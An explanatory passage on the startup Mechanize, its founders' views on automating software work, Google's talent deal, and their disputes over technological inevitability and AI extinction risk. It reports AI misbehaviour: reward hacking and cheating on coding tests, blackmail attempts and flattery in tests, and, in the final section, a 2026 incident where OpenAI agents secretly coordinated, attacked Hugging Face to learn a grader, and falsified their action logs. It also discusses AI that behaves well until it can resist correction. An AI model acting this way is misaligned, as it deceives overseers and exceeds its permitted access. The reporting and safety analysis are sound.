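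High prices do not ensure a good supply of tasks, either. Barber and Denain's interviewees said it was very hard to make more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was difficult. Mechanize gives each task to a full-time engineer, which helps with this but limits how many tasks the company can produce.

The interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove. If the grader accepts this, the lab has used its compute to teach the model to cheat. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and an expensive task is worth its price only if someone has done that testing.

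### Among the first jobs to go, and among the last

Mechanize began with software engineering because computers can check much of the work automatically. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu explained how they expected the job to disappear. They blamed models' weaknesses mainly on a lack of suitable data. Internet text had been enough to teach models language, but not to make them dependable workers. They compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little, however much computing power was used.

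They planned to start with examples of professionals at work, so that a model would succeed at least occasionally, and then improve it with RL in realistic environments. They acknowledged that RL tended to make models good at the trained tasks and not much else. They expected this to change as environments became richer and more varied, just as models had gained general abilities from large amounts of text.

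Much of the company's long-term aim depends on that expectation. If skills do not carry over well, developers will need separate training material for each kind of work, and automating the whole economy will take far longer. One environment founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to make but did not transfer as well to other abilities. This is only one person's view, and mathematics tasks are much simpler than the simulated offices Mechanize's founders had in mind.

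The founders predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code, but that most engineers would not immediately lose their jobs. They noted that compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for the machine, already produce nearly all machine code, and that programmers have moved on to other work. Engineers would likewise spend more time planning, testing and coordinating. The profession would be fully automated only when technology companies no longer needed anyone with engineering expertise. By then, AI would be able to do almost anything a person can do at a computer, and would probably have taken over a large share of other office work. Software engineering might therefore be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" office jobs that AI takes over.

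The prediction about writing code has come true at Mechanize. The company warned applicants in its job description that they would write little code directly because "humans writing code is too slow". Its engineers mostly tell coding agents what to do and judge the results, and agents already do part of the work of creating new tasks. Tests have also had to become much harder. In May 2026 Mechanize introduced GBA Eval, which gives an agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

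The company's experience so far also fits the prediction that engineers would remain useful. It had about 35 staff in 2026 and was still hiring engineers. However, these engineers specialize in finding the weaknesses of AI models, so demand for them is weak evidence about the prospects of ordinary programmers. It is still unknown whether software engineering will be among the last office jobs to be automated, because AI has not yet taken over most of the others.

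The Decoder reported that, among the founders, Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years to train agents for any computer-based job, while Besiroglu and Erdil thought it could take 20 to 30. Besiroglu's estimate implies 2045 at the earliest, about five years later than the date he had given Patel for a complete remote worker.

### Customers, funding and the Google deal

Mechanize describes its customers only as "the leading AI labs". It competes with other start-ups and with older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor. The labs also build environments themselves, partly to avoid paying a supplier's margin and partly to keep their training plans secret. Barber and Denain found that contracts in the industry were often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

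In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the new investors received less than 2% of the company. Four months later, Google was reportedly discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, over three times that valuation. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed this from a *Business Insider* report based on four people familiar with the talks. Google would hire some of the staff and receive a non-exclusive licence to the technology, but would not buy the company. Google's models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic at coding, the skill that Mechanize's tasks train.

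Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which also relayed reporting from *Business Insider*. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. IT之家 did not give a final price, though $1.5 billion had been under discussion earlier. Such deals let a large company obtain people and technology without the antitrust review that a formal merger would face. Google had made a similar deal in 2025 for the team behind the coding tool Windsurf.

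Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. If the licence is non-exclusive, as the August reports described it, the company can still sell the same technology to Google's rivals. But customers may have to tell Mechanize which abilities their models lack, and some may hesitate now that its co-founder and other former staff work for a competitor.

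## The dispute over inevitability and AI risk, 2025 and 2026

When Mechanize chose software engineering as the first job to automate, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum called the plan even more irresponsible than they had expected. AI research is largely writing and running software, so a company that makes models better at engineering may help laboratories build the next models sooner, leaving less time to learn how to make them safe.

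Barnett, speaking only for himself, replied that he thought a software-only takeoff was unlikely, so automating engineers would matter mainly because they earn a large and growing share of office wages. He said he would support the work even if he expected a takeoff, because faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today and would not predictably cause harms large enough to outweigh them. One critic asked whether a takeoff was unlikely enough to justify the risk.

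Besiroglu was less sure than Barnett of the first point. He had told Patel that a takeoff would be quite likely if AI matched people by 2027, so the second point matters more. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if advanced AI ended all those deaths, getting it a year sooner would save at most that share. By this rough calculation, hurrying would do more harm than good, even for people alive today, if it raised the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

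All three founders later signed two essays relevant to this bargain. They argued in one that nobody can prevent full automation, and in the other that the case for expecting AI to kill everyone is very weak.

### The argument for inevitability

*The future of AI is already written* (2025), which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published in October, defends a strong form of technological determinism. This is the view that physical limits and economic incentives, and not choice, determine which technologies people develop and roughly when. The founders compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Their argument has five steps:

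1. Technologies build on one another in a fixed order, and people usually find each one soon after it becomes possible.
2. A society can give up a technology that has good substitutes or slow benefits, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
3. AI that replaces workers offers such an advantage, and tools that only assist workers cannot match it.
4. Full automation is therefore inevitable, and people can only hasten it or wait for others to bring it about.
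5. The benefits will probably far exceed the costs, so it is better to hasten it.

The founders based the first step on simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies also converged. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, woven cotton, bureaucracies and the concept of zero.

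These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop Hall, so his success is weak evidence of whether a society could hold back a technology it feared.

The founders' examples of failed bans are more relevant. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and still could not contain Protestantism. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the effort collapsed within five years. The founders argued that nuclear power, an apparent counterexample, was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They thought nuclear weapons were a better test, since nothing else matches them, and many countries built them despite international opposition. They accepted human cloning as an exception so far, but thought it proved little because it would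 take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

Nuclear weapons are an awkward example for the founders, however. Most countries have never built them. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cited nuclear arms control as a system that slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, and many people who worry about AI would be glad to slow its spread to the same degree.

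In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs builds AI to assist individual people, attacked the idea of a fixed order. Drago pointed out that Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Roman concrete went out of use for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can answer that wheels and good concrete eventually reached everyone, but Drago objected that no evidence could refute a theory that allows unlimited time. Such a theory would also be of little use to Mechanize, because it could not predict whether full automation will come in this century or a much later one.

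Drago's main proposal was differential technological development, or deliberately developing safer technologies before more dangerous ones. Governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Drago wanted investors and engineers to give similar early support to AI that assists people. But energy sources have many substitutes, and the founders already accept that people have some choice over such technologies. The disagreement is about whether AI that assists people can be a good enough substitute for full automation.

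The founders used the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Drago replied that makers of assisting tools could improve them faster because the tools are more useful today and have more potential customers, but Drago could not guarantee that this would be enough. The founders' argument is stronger in the long run. A system that needs a person can expand only as fast as the number of people grows, which is also the central assumption of Besiroglu's growth models.

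### What would still be open to choice

The date of full automation is uncertain even if full automation is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues conceded that regulation might delay a technology, and their advice to hasten AI makes sense only if people can change the timing. Earlier automation may bring cures sooner, but a delay would allow more time for safety research and new laws, so inevitability is not a reason to hurry.

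Keller, a fellow determinist, argued in *Water Above the Ocean* that the founders had drawn the wrong lesson, because the route to an inevitable outcome also matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, Keller wrote, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. A critic on LessWrong made a related point about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. Petrov's decision shows that one person's judgement can matter enormously once a dangerous technology exists, even if humanity could not have avoided developing it.

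The founders ended their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thought that people who truly believed full automation was inevitable would not need to recruit. That doesn't follow, because new engineers could make it happen sooner. But then Mechanize must accept responsibility for both effects of its work. If it brings full automation forward by a month, people get the cures a month sooner and have a month less to prepare. If a competitor would otherwise do the same work just as fast, Mechanize causes neither effect.

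The case for acceleration therefore depends on the last step, that full automation is desirable, which the founders defended in only a few sentences. They expected material abundance, cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They did not estimate the harms or explain how the benefits would reach everyone. Keller complained that they supported the claim with "a paragraph and a half of possibilities" and no evidence. Keller wanted the founders to argue properly that speed was worth the risk, but did not ask for a halt to American AI and accepted that delay would lead to deaths.

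Barnett had already described one of the harms in his own 2025 article, which Drago quoted at length. If AI can do every job, and land and energy remain scarce, each additional worker adds less to output than the last. Wages could then fall towards the cost of running an AI system, which may be less than a person needs to live. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

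Mechanize repeated Besiroglu's earlier point that people could live on income other than wages, and added that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale, even though the wealthy would prefer to pay less. Drago and Keller both replied by pointing to states that rely on oil or other natural resources, whose governments often treat citizens badly because they do not depend on citizens' work. Mechanize cited Qatar as a success, but Drago considered it an exception. The critics' worry is well founded, because today's welfare states developed where governments needed workers and taxpayers. Full automation would remove that need, so existing redistribution is weak evidence that redistribution would continue. Barnett himself had warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

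### The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods produce AI systems with strange and unpredictable goals, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will pursue those goals and kill everyone as a side effect.

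The founders' main complaint was that the theory made no testable predictions about existing systems. They wrote that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train models to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour reveals little about the models' goals. The founders compared this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work is trying to poison the office.

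The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people trust colleagues based on long experience of human beings, including ones who had the chance to do harm, and they have no such experience with AI. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. noted that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world. A model with hostile goals would therefore gain nothing by attacking now, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win.

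Yet the founders were right that this makes the theory hard to refute. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post broadly sympathetic to them, agreed and added that much of a person's estimate of the danger comes from their starting assumptions. People who assume that developers make new technologies safe by trial and error want proof of danger, but others think building something more powerful than humanity is obviously risky and want proof that it is safe.

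Yudkowsky and Soares listed some evidence of "alien drives", including models that attempted blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or made antisemitic remarks. The founders answered that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human. S.K. disputed that it is recognisably human. xAI's chatbot Grok began to call itself "MechaHitler" after, by one account, the company had merely told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and few people would react to such an instruction that way.

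One reader told Barnett and colleagues that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be likely to cause a disaster. Another correctly replied that this is a different argument from the book's. The founders may have refuted the book's claim about alien goals, but its conclusion could still be right, because human drives can be dangerous too.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who like ice cream, so training may also produce goals that nobody intended. In their most technical argument, the founders replied that "you do get what you train for." They argued that evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a model in the direction that reduces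 its errors. The founders considered this more like the way a child learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

The difference is real, and several critics of the essay accepted it. But access to every parameter does not give developers control over the result. A commenter pointed out that the rule for adjusting the parameters is simple, and that developers choose what to reward largely by trial and error. Many different goals could also produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour in new situations. Mechanize faces this problem in its own work, where engineers spend most of their time correcting graders because a model learns whatever earns a high score, even when that differs from what the engineer wanted.

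The founders' last argument was that developers can make AI safe in the usual way, by releasing a version, observing what goes wrong and improving it. Models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became much easier to control through this process. Yudkowsky and Soares think the method will fail because every safety technique must work on the first AI able to defeat humanity, and nobody can test it on such a system beforehand. Instead of a sharp line, the founders expected a long middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, could resist control in some circumstances but could not take over the world.

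Gradual progress would help but not remove the problem. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that can successfully resist correction. If that system's goals conflict with its developers' goals, it has a reason to behave well until it can resist. Success with weaker systems does not test this, because they could not have gained anything by resisting. A period of intermediate systems makes people safer only if systems with bad goals reveal them before they can resist correction, and developers notice and respond. S.K. gave the example of AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company improves its models step by step and overlooks a growing problem. The scenario shows that such a failure is conceivable, but it is little evidence of how likely the failure is.

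The founders called sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking "certainly concerning". They thought the most plausible future risks would resemble faults in existing systems.

Some readers distrusted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* because its authors ran a company that profits from faster AI. In a February 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett admitted that he stood to gain far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but said he had publicly doubted the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, well before he planned to start a company. This makes it unlikely that money created his opinions, though his financial interest may still make them harder to give up.

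### The incidents of 2026

A much more serious case of reward hacking occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

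The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They looked for ways to pass anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

The founders could read the incident as support for their position. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* described the operation as reward hacking, one of the two risks the founders had named in November. The agents were trying to pass, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident also strengthens the commercial case for the careful checking of tasks that Mechanize sells, since the agents would have had less reason to cheat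 if fewer tasks had been impossible.

Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, a typical case of reward hacking had involved a single agent editing a test or reading an answer file. Cotra felt that the July attack was more than halfway from there to an AI takeover. Cotra expected that agents could probably run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months, and feared that later agents would cover their tracks better. "More than halfway" is an impression, but the increase in scale and cooperation is well documented.

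The attack fits both theories of training equally well. The agents had learned to seek high scores and did so, which is consistent with the founders' claim that developers get what they train for. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, because OpenAI had not wanted its agents to break into another company.

It is more informative about safety through trial and error. As the founders predicted, agents that were far from able to take over the world revealed a serious fault that people could study. But according to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The company therefore either missed the early signs or failed to fix the problem in time.

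The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. According to METR, Anthropic had described similar cases in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR urged companies to record such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally in investigations led by independent researchers. Cheating to pass a test and pursuing a hidden goal can look alike from outside, so these investigations would be better evidence about the founders' view than a count of incidents.
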